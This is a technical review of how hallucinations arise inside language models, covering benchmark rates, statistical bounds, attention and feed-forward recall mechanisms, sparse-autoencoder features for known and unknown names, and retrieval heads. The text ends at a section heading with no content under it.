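# How hallucinations arise inside language models: attention, hidden-state drift and false outputs

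## What a hallucination is and how a model produces text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers fit it to a very large collection of documents, and it then writes by choosing one small piece of text after another. Some of the sentences it writes are false but just as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call a fluent output a hallucination if it is false or if the source supplied to the model does not support it. The word comes from human perception, although no perception is involved here. Anyone with access to a model's weights can study the problem by recording every number the model computes as it produces a false sentence. Researchers use these recordings to find out where in the computation the falsehood appears and whether changing the numbers would prevent it.

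### Kinds of hallucination, and how common they are

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a confident answer that isn't true. That definition works for quiz questions, but it leaves out cases where the model misreports a text it was given.

A contextual hallucination contradicts or goes beyond a text the model was given, such as a document to summarise or a web page returned by a search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes an example from HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. A model cited a real source about SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, but made up part of what the source contained. On HalluHard's research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7%, but its rate of claims that the cited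 source did not support was still 29.5%, down from 83.9%.

A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world that a model makes when answering from its training alone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

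In that case the model presumably lacks the fact. In other cases it gives the right answer to the same question under a different prompt. *HACK* by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under one prompt, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt opened with a request for truthful and accurate responses. The difference matters for any attempt to look inside the model, because a detector can find the right answer, or an intervention can bring it out, only if the model has it, as in the Greenland case.

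How often strong models hallucinate depends heavily on what one counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) tests factual recall. Among the questions a model does not get right, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the next lowest is 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, this model answers about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it does not get right. On HalluHard, which sets a different task and covers older models, Fan and Delsad (2026) measured an average hallucination rate of 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and 60.0% without.

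### Why models guess at all

A model could always write "I don't know", but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues explain why with a statistical argument that has one part for each stage of training. The first stage is pretraining, in which developers fit the model to a large body of text, and the second is post-training, in which they adjust it to be a useful assistant.

For pretraining, they compare writing with a yes/no task called Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a statement and must label it valid or an error. Half the test statements come from the training distribution, which the authors assume to contain no errors, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every string: accept a string as valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. The result is

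$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its misclassification rate on Is-It-Valid, and $|V|$ is the number of valid strings. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability that the model puts on the accepted strings and the probability that the training distribution puts on them.

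The bound comes from adding up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The classifier wrongly accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the model's probability of generating one of them. It also wrongly rejects some valid statements, and their share of the training distribution is within $\delta$ of the total probability that the model puts on rejected strings. Rejected valid strings hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, and errors hold the rest. The bound has a factor of two because each kind of mistake has half weight in the mixed test.

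For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates. $\delta$ should also be small after ordinary pretraining, because if it were large, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted strings would improve the model's fit, so training would tend to remove the gap. The remaining term, the misclassification rate, is high for arbitrary facts like these, because no pattern connects a person to a birthday. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one with pretraining only) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound uses facts seen once because their share is a standard estimate of how much probability belongs to facts not seen at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of this bound, without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

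Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a model being poorly suited to the task, rather than to missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute this to models processing text in multi-letter chunks. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells out the word and correctly counts one D.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests reward guessing. When a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining if there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine are graded this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only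 when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise declines would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. The bound also gives only a minimum number of errors. It doesn't depend on how a language model works inside, so it can't show where in the computation the errors arise. The argument from rare facts doesn't explain the Arctic fox error, because the model could produce the right answer in that case, and explaining it requires tracing the computation.

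### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Krishnamurthy (2026) writes out as equations in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000 entries. For each token in a prompt such as "The dog chased", the model looks up a vector called an embedding, which in Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers. This embedding is the token's hidden state at layer 0, and every later layer revises it.

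Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token's hidden state and a key vector from the hidden state of each token so far. The inner product of the query with each key gives that token's score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head also computes a value vector from each token's hidden state and uses the weights to take a weighted sum of these vectors. At "chased", a head might put most of its weight on "dog". Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and none of them can use information from later tokens.

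A feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. Much of what the model learned in training sits in these layers. Neither operation overwrites the hidden state; each adds its output to it:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{feed-forward}^{(l)}$$

In most models, the feed-forward layer receives the state after the attention output has been added, and a normalisation step rescales the inputs, but the sum has the same form. The running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much any single head or feed-forward layer contributed to the final vector.

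After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state of the newest token into one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Krishnamurthy gives an example with three candidate tokens after "The dog chased", where logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The model then samples a token according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50 (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46, which don't follow from his logits). At temperatures near zero the model always takes the most probable token.

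No step in this procedure checks the candidate token against facts about the world. Suppose the model has no usable information about someone's birthday. The softmax still returns probabilities that add up to one, so the model produces a date unless tokens that begin an admission of ignorance get a good share of the probability. The model then appends the sampled token to the text and runs again, processing its own words in the same way as the user's.

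### Two axes of change

A model's internal state can therefore change along two axes. Within one prediction, the hidden state changes from layer to layer. As the text grows, it also changes from one decoding step to the next. In each decoding step, the model produces a token and then takes it as input. Researchers describe both kinds of change as dynamical processes, but the dynamical terms don't fit both equally well.

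A dynamical process has a state and a rule that updates it. The sequence of states is the process's trajectory. An attractor is a state or region towards which the system moves, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. For a marble in a bowl, the resting place at the bottom is the attractor and the inside of the bowl is the basin. In this literature, drift is the measured change of a hidden state or an attention pattern relative to a stated baseline.

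If each layer is treated as a time step, the state is the set of hidden states at layer $l$, and the rule that updates it is that layer's attention and feed-forward computation. A textbook attractor needs a fixed rule and unlimited time, but each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the process ends after a few dozen steps. Across layers, "attractor" can therefore only mean, loosely, that many different starting states end up close together.

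The same network runs at every decoding step. Krishnamurthy takes the state $S_t$ to be the stored keys and values of all tokens up to step $t$, and writes the update as $S_{t+1} = T(S_t, x_{t+1})$, where $x_{t+1}$ is the newly sampled token. The current state and the new token fully determine the next state, so chance enters only through sampling. Later tokens can't change what the model has stored for earlier ones, so an error stays in the state unchanged, at least until it falls outside the text the model can use. Attractors make more sense across decoding steps, and a familiar example is a model stuck repeating one phrase. However, the state grows with each token, so it never returns exactly to an earlier one. Studies usually track something of fixed size instead, such as the last layer's hidden state.

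Krishnamurthy argues that an error persists because the network neither amplifies small deviations much nor pulls them back towards the facts. His explanation does not involve a false attractor. It is an interpretation of the equations that he calls consistent with earlier findings, but his review does not test it.

### Tools and datasets

Researchers use the logit lens to see which token the hidden state at a middle layer would make most likely. They pass that hidden state through the output matrix and softmax as if it came from the last layer. Repeating this at each layer shows how the leading candidates change through the model. But a middle layer may hold information in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode, so the absence of the right answer from the candidates is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

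A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property such as truth. It is usually linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. Simhi and colleagues, for example, train probes on the vector at the final answer token in layer 15 and hold back 30% of their examples for testing. Good results on held-back examples show that an observer can read the property from the state, but not that the model uses it.

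Researchers usually report detection results as an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random true answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figure doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but it can make a detector look better than it is when hallucinations are rare. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.88 might catch 80% of false answers while also flagging 20% of true ones. If 5 answers in 100 are false, it catches 4 of them and raises 19 false alarms.

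Researchers have to change a hidden state to find out what it does. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy an internal state from one run into the same place in the other, and let the computation continue. They could do this with the Greenland question by taking a hidden state from the run that ends in "polar bear" and inserting it into the run that ends in "Arctic fox". If the probability of "polar bear" rises, that state carries something that affects the answer. They can repeat the swap at other layers and tokens to map where the effect is large.

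Steering also changes the state, but with a general direction in place of a state from one particular run. A common recipe, which Simhi and colleagues follow, averages the internal vectors from true answers and from hallucinated ones and adds the difference during generation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention, which acts on the 48 attention heads whose outputs best separate true from false answers. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence what the model writes. It is harder to tell whether the model relies on that direction without the intervention, especially if the effect appears only at a strength that pushes the state outside its normal range.

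Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception, so that repeating what people often say gives a false answer.
- TriviaQA has trivia questions with short answers, the Greenland one among them, which researchers often pose without any supporting document.
- HaluEval has correct and hallucinated responses in question answering, dialogue and summarisation, with many of the hallucinations written by ChatGPT on request.
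- RAGTruth has responses that models wrote from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked the words that the documents don't support.
- MuSiQue has questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

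## How a false answer forms across the layers

When a model completes "The capital city of France is", it computes its prediction from the hidden state of the last token, "is". Anything the network has stored about France therefore has to reach that token from the token "France". Researchers first traced this route in correct answers. Studies of false answers examine the same route to find the step that failed.

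### How a model recalls a fact

Researchers usually break a fact into a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an attribute (Paris), and they describe recall in three steps. Early and middle feed-forward layers add information about France to the hidden state at the subject's last token (enrichment). Attention brings the relation to the prompt's last token. Attention heads in later layers then extract the attribute from the enriched state and add it to the residual stream at the prompt's last token (extraction).

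Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found the two ends of this route with a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They run the model three times. In the first run, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a single hidden state from the first run. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it brings back:

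$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention later copies them to the last token.

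To test this, they rewrote the weights of one middle feed-forward layer to store a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. A successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but the original fact may be stored elsewhere. As Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Hase and colleagues showed that editing weights outside the place where tracing locates a fact can also change it.

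Geva and colleagues studied how information moves between tokens by blocking the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a few layers at a time. They used about 1,200 correctly answered prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, but at earlier layers. So the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

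They also used the logit lens to examine what the subject's state contains by the time attention reads it. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Across subjects, nearly half of the top 50 tokens in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the feed-forward outputs from ten consecutive early layers cut that share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

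The answer's average rank in this enriched state was only about 1,000. An attention output at the last token then moved it to first place in 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, and a feed-forward output did so in 31.3%. In 30.2% of the cases where attention did this, a head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute. These results revise Meng and colleagues' 2022 account, because enrichment starts in earlier layers than they had emphasised and attention weights seem to hold some of the facts themselves.

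Later work on other models mostly supports this account. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar causal pattern in GPT-J. It also found a strong early attention effect at the subject's last token, which probably reflects attention joining the pieces of a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar route in Google's Gemma 2 models by patching states from prompts about known subjects into prompts about unknown ones.

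### Early and late failures

A false answer could come from weak enrichment or from failed extraction. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, separated these cases on about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts. They applied the logit lens to each layer's feed-forward output at the subject's last token and recorded the right answer's best rank across all layers. They counted an error as an enrichment failure if the right answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama-2). Otherwise, the information was apparently available, and they counted the error as an extraction failure.

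| Model | Correct answers | Errors from weak enrichment | Errors from failed extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The exact shares depend on a generous threshold. If Llama-2's 32 layers were independent, a random token would enter the top 1% in at least one of them just over a quarter of the time. The real figure is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but some of the "extraction failures" may still be cases where the model never had the fact. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, which could cause the opposite error of counting a fact as missing when the model had it.

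A patching experiment by Yu and colleagues gives the split some support. They added noise to the subject's embeddings and kept the noise samples that happened to make the model prefer the right answer. They then swapped single outputs between the original run and the corrected one, though the paper describes the swap in both directions, so it is unclear which run received the patch. The outputs with large effects came from lower feed-forward layers at the subject in enrichment failures, and from upper attention layers just before the answer in extraction failures.

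The two kinds of error also respond differently to the noise, which failed to bring out the right answer in 86% of trials for enrichment failures but only 45% for extraction failures. This fits the idea that in extraction failures the right answer is already nearly the model's most probable output. In extraction failures, the subject's embedding is also closer to the wrong answer's than to the right one's, with average association scores of 1.69 and 1.17. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain in enrichment failures, but their figures show lower entropy for those errors (4.54 against 4.76), which means more certainty. A measure of the model's confidence therefore probably can't distinguish the two kinds of error.

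### Right and wrong answers layer by layer

The cleanest test of failed recall uses facts that the model demonstrably has, as with Greenland's polar bear. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected such cases by asking Llama-2-7B-chat for the same fact in several wordings. They kept pairs in which one wording got the right answer and another didn't, then tracked the probabilities of the candidate answers through the 32 layers at the prompt's last token. They used the logit lens and also the tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction for each layer, so it can decode middle layers better.

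When the model answers correctly, the right answer's probability rises steeply around layer 20 and stays high. When the wording makes the model fail, that probability usually never gets as high. For each relation, Jiang and colleagues found the layer where the right answer most often ranked first, then averaged the results over relations. The right answer ranked first in 78% of cases under wordings that worked and in 31% under wordings that failed. So in roughly three failures out of ten, the right answer ranked first at some middle layer and then lost that position in later layers.

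The wrong output develops differently. The logit lens detects it only in the last two layers, but the tuned lens detects it from the first layers onwards, before the model could have finished processing the question. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as early guessing that bypasses recall. For prompts about capital cities, the average curve for right answers has a jump in the middle and later layers that is missing from the curve for wrong outputs.

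But their definition of a hallucination is wider than the usual one. In a sample of about 200 errors, only about half named a wrong entity, and the rest were irrelevant or uncertain replies. One prompt asked for the mathematician Isaac Barrow's professional field and ended in "It is". The model continued that this was "not clear" from the biographical information. The first token, "not", naturally follows "It is" whatever the subject, so it could easily score well from the first layer, and some of the early guessing may just reflect grammar.

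Jiang and colleagues attribute the late loss mainly to feed-forward layers, which lower the score of the right answer and raise that of the wrong output near the end of the network. Yu and colleagues attribute it to upper attention layers. The two findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues patched feed-forward outputs only at the subject, so they could not have detected a late feed-forward effect at the last token. Part of the evidence for that effect comes from adding up each layer's contribution to a token's score, which describes the computation without changing it. Jiang and colleagues also set individual outputs to zero in over 200 pairs. With failing wordings, removing outputs at the subject barely affected the final answer, so the error seems to begin when the model processes the question. However, zero is an unusual value for these outputs, and the value itself may affect the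 network in addition to the missing information.

The curves can also be used to detect hallucinations, with up to 88% accuracy in this study. *TriLens* (2026) extends the idea by reading attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream separately at every layer.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model could avoid some false answers by declining to answer when it has no information about the subject. To do that, it needs an internal signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for one.

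A single coordinate of a hidden state rarely has one clear meaning, because models represent more concepts than they have coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and the activation $a_j(x)$ is zero for most directions on any token. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active directions, which keeps their number small. Researchers call these directions features and name them after the texts that activate them most. Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for San Francisco and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. The names are human interpretations, and the reconstruction always loses part of the original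 state.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They gave each feature a separation score, the share of known subjects that activate it minus the share of unknown ones (or the reverse, for features of unknown subjects). They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four categories, to exclude any that work only for films, for example. The best ones were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. The "unknown" feature activates on invented names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

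Ferrando and colleagues also changed the features to test whether they cause refusals or only correlate with them. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, adding the "unknown" direction to the chat model's hidden states raised refusals to almost 100%. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, far outside the normal range, although the researchers compared them with ten random features at the same strength. Removing the direction is a better test of what the model normally relies on. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results. The features came from the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

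The same features also affect recall. Attention heads that extract attributes attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the "unknown" direction at a known name lowered that attention, and adding the "known" direction raised it. An unfamiliar name can therefore both make refusal more likely and weaken extraction. But the features have little effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown subject, Gemma 2 2B still favored "yes", and steering changed this only slightly.

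### A default refusal and how it misfires

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such signals lead to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers. They drew a graph of which features raise or lower which others on a given prompt. The graph describes the stand-in, so they checked their main findings by changing features in the original model.

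In one test, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good causal evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, at least for this prompt.

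The same method shows how Claude handles a known and an unknown name. When a user asks for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, early layers combine "Michael" and "Jordan" at the last token of the name and add associations such as basketball, if Claude works like the GPT-2 and Gemma models. Claude's graph has features specific to Michael Jordan, which activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. The ordinary format of a conversation with a user is enough to activate another group, the "can't answer" features, which favour a refusal. The known-answer features suppress this group. Later attention heads can then bring the sport to the last token of the prompt, and the model answers "Basketball". The graph doesn't explain how the heads do this, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given.

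If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the word "sport" still activates features that favour naming a sport. But no known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, so the model outputs an apology saying it has no record of him. Anthropic described declining by default as counter-intuitive. This default appears to come from post-training, since the same model continues the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

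Lindsey and colleagues tested both cases. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it output words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse in Jordan's case, and the interventions generally had to be large compared with normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

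The researchers forced the false answer in the Batkin experiment, but the model also produced one without intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because his name is familiar, and they held back the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper he wrote. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

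The Karpathy case is a single example, and the method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts tested. Still, the case is unusually direct evidence of how a model produced a particular made-up answer. It can't explain the errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, in which the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it.

### When the input carries no information

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of unfamiliar input. They fed 1.3 million images of random noise to a vision transformer called CLIP and trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states at each layer. For a sample of the autoencoder's features, they then found the 16 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated each feature most. For many features, these photographs had closely related labels, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on hidden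 states from noise. Some features also passed a causal test, in which adding the feature's direction changed the model's label for all 32 neutral images in a batch. Noise evidently moves CLIP's hidden states along directions that CLIP also uses for real objects.

In their text experiment, Suresh and colleagues cut passages into short sequences of words and shuffled them before giving them to Pythia-160m, a very small language model. The shorter the sequences, the more of the autoencoder's features became active, with the largest increase in the middle layers. They take this as a sign that the model imposes more concepts on less structured input. But the number of active features would also rise if the autoencoder, which they trained on ordinary text, simply needed more features to reconstruct the unusual states that scrambled text produces.

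A further experiment on contextual errors links these features to hallucination. Gemma 2B summarised long texts, and a separate model scored each summary for unsupported content. A linear regression then predicted the scores from the features that the source text activated before Gemma began the summary. Suresh and colleagues call these predictions reliable. But some texts are harder to summarise, and that difficulty could produce both the feature pattern and the errors. The steering test on images doesn't rule this out, because it changed labels, not the faithfulness of a summary.

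### Hallucination neurons

Some researchers have tried to narrow the location down to single neurons, the units inside a feed-forward layer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate, including in settings unlike the one used to select them. These neurons are already predictive in base models, which agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that post-training uses existing signals. Changing the neurons' activity also changed the model's over-compliance, its tendency to go along with a prompt when it shouldn't. This is evidence that the neurons affect a behaviour that can lead to false answers, a narrower claim than the name "hallucination neurons" suggests.

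*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the work on several models and datasets. Detection held up, with a larger advantage than the original paper claimed. In tests with 500 samples and five random seeds, suppressing the selected neurons also changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones did. However, the claim that the behaviour resides in these particular neurons did not hold up.

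The reason is that both studies look for a small set by training a probe with a penalty on the size of its weights, which drives most weights to zero. If twenty neurons rise and fall together, one of them gives the probe nearly all the information it needs, and the penalty pushes the weights on the other nineteen toward zero. The list is therefore short even when the signal is spread across many neurons. When the re-test ran the selection on three question-answering datasets, no neuron appeared on all three lists. A probe trained on one dataset can still work on another, because the neurons on its list stand in for larger groups that are active in both.

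## Attention heads that copy from the context

A user who supplies a document usually wants the answer to come from it, even if the model learned something different in training. To answer from the document, the model has to copy the relevant words to the end of the text, and a small share of its attention heads does most of this copying. A contextual hallucination could arise if these heads attend to the wrong place, or if later parts of the network override what they copied.

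### How a head copies

At token $i$, an attention head adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \leq i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight on that token. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ computes the value vector and maps it back to the residual stream. So the weights determine which tokens the head reads, and the matrix determines what it writes. A head copies a word if it puts most of its attention weight on that word and its matrix turns the word's vector into one that raises the same word's logit.

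Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "rainy" and "dry". Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by the embedding matrix on one side and the output matrix on the other gives a table with a row for each word the head might read and a column for each word whose logit it might change. Two heads could have these tables:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

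When the head with table $M_1$ reads "rainy", it raises the logit of "rainy" by 2 and that of "dry" by only 0.5. The head with table $M_2$ reads "rainy" and mostly promotes "dry". This difference shows in the tables' eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales particular combinations of words. A positive eigenvalue means that reading a combination raises the logits of that same combination. $M_1$ has eigenvalues of 2.5 and 1.5, while $M_2$ has 2.5 and −1.5.

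Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021 finding copying heads by counting positive eigenvalues. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) considered this too slow for large models, so in *ReDeEP* they estimated the result from the trace (the sum of the table's diagonal entries) and from bounds on the eigenvalues. The estimate is crude because the trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, and one large positive eigenvalue can outweigh many small negative ones. They also ranked heads by the trace's absolute value, which would place a head that strongly suppresses the words it reads alongside one that strongly copies them.

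### Retrieval heads and the needle test

Eigenvalues describe what a head would write, but not whether it attends to the right word. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified heads by their behaviour instead. They hid a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asked the model to retrieve it. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that receive the head's largest attention weight just as the model generates them.

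Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. A base model and its fine-tuned versions had nearly the same retrieval heads, with correlations above 0.8 between their scores.

The score only shows that a head attended to the word the model wrote. To find out whether the model needs these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them. When they masked the top 50, about 5% of the total, every model's needle-test score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. When they masked only the strongest heads, the model tended to recover part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. As they masked more, it increasingly wrote fluent sentences with no basis in the text, such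 as that the best thing to do is visit the Golden Gate Bridge. Some decoding methods use this effect by contrasting a masked model with the intact one.

Masking also lowered Mistral-7B's F1 score (word overlap with the right answer) by up to 23.1% on questions about news articles too recent for the training data. It barely changed the model's direct answers to standard benchmark questions, but it hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

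These results show that the model needs retrieval heads to quote a document, but because the researchers masked the heads themselves, they don't show that head failure causes ordinary hallucinations. The evidence on errors without masking is observational. Sometimes the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage, and the model extracted the wrong information. When the model made something up, the heads attended mainly to the first token of the input.

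### A set that changes at every step

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that different heads do the copying at different decoding steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads met the copying condition at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps, meaning the number of heads active at both divided by the number active at either, averaged only 0.28.

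They also compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copy most often, and the overlap was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. If all 13 active heads were on the longer list, the overlap would still be only 0.13, because the 87 inactive heads count against it. An overlap of 0.12 therefore means that nearly all the heads active at a typical step are on the longer list, which contradicts their conclusion that even a longer list leaves most of them out. For the list of 20, an overlap of 0.35 means roughly two thirds of the active heads are on it.

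Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find the active heads, masked them, and generated the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. Some of that difference comes from the design, which selects heads that point to the right token at that very step. Other heads from the fixed list became active and partly compensated, but accuracy still fell from 1 to 0 by the time 20 active heads were masked.

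A small neural network could predict from the last layer's hidden state which heads were copying at the same step, with F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.86 across five models. The hidden state also correlated with the heads' activity two steps later, at up to 0.915, which Lin and colleagues interpret as planning. A simpler explanation is that the hidden state only indicates that the model is in the middle of copying. The needle in their masking tests was a long random string, and if the correlations come from similar needles, such a signal would also predict the heads' activity over the next few steps.

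Tracking heads step by step has so far brought a modest practical benefit. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which passages the model could see. Choosing the heads anew at each retrieval, instead of keeping them fixed, raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score from 0.51 to 0.56. Fixed heads did better for Llama-3.2-3B, and for the other three models the difference was below 0.02.

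### ReDeEP's two scores

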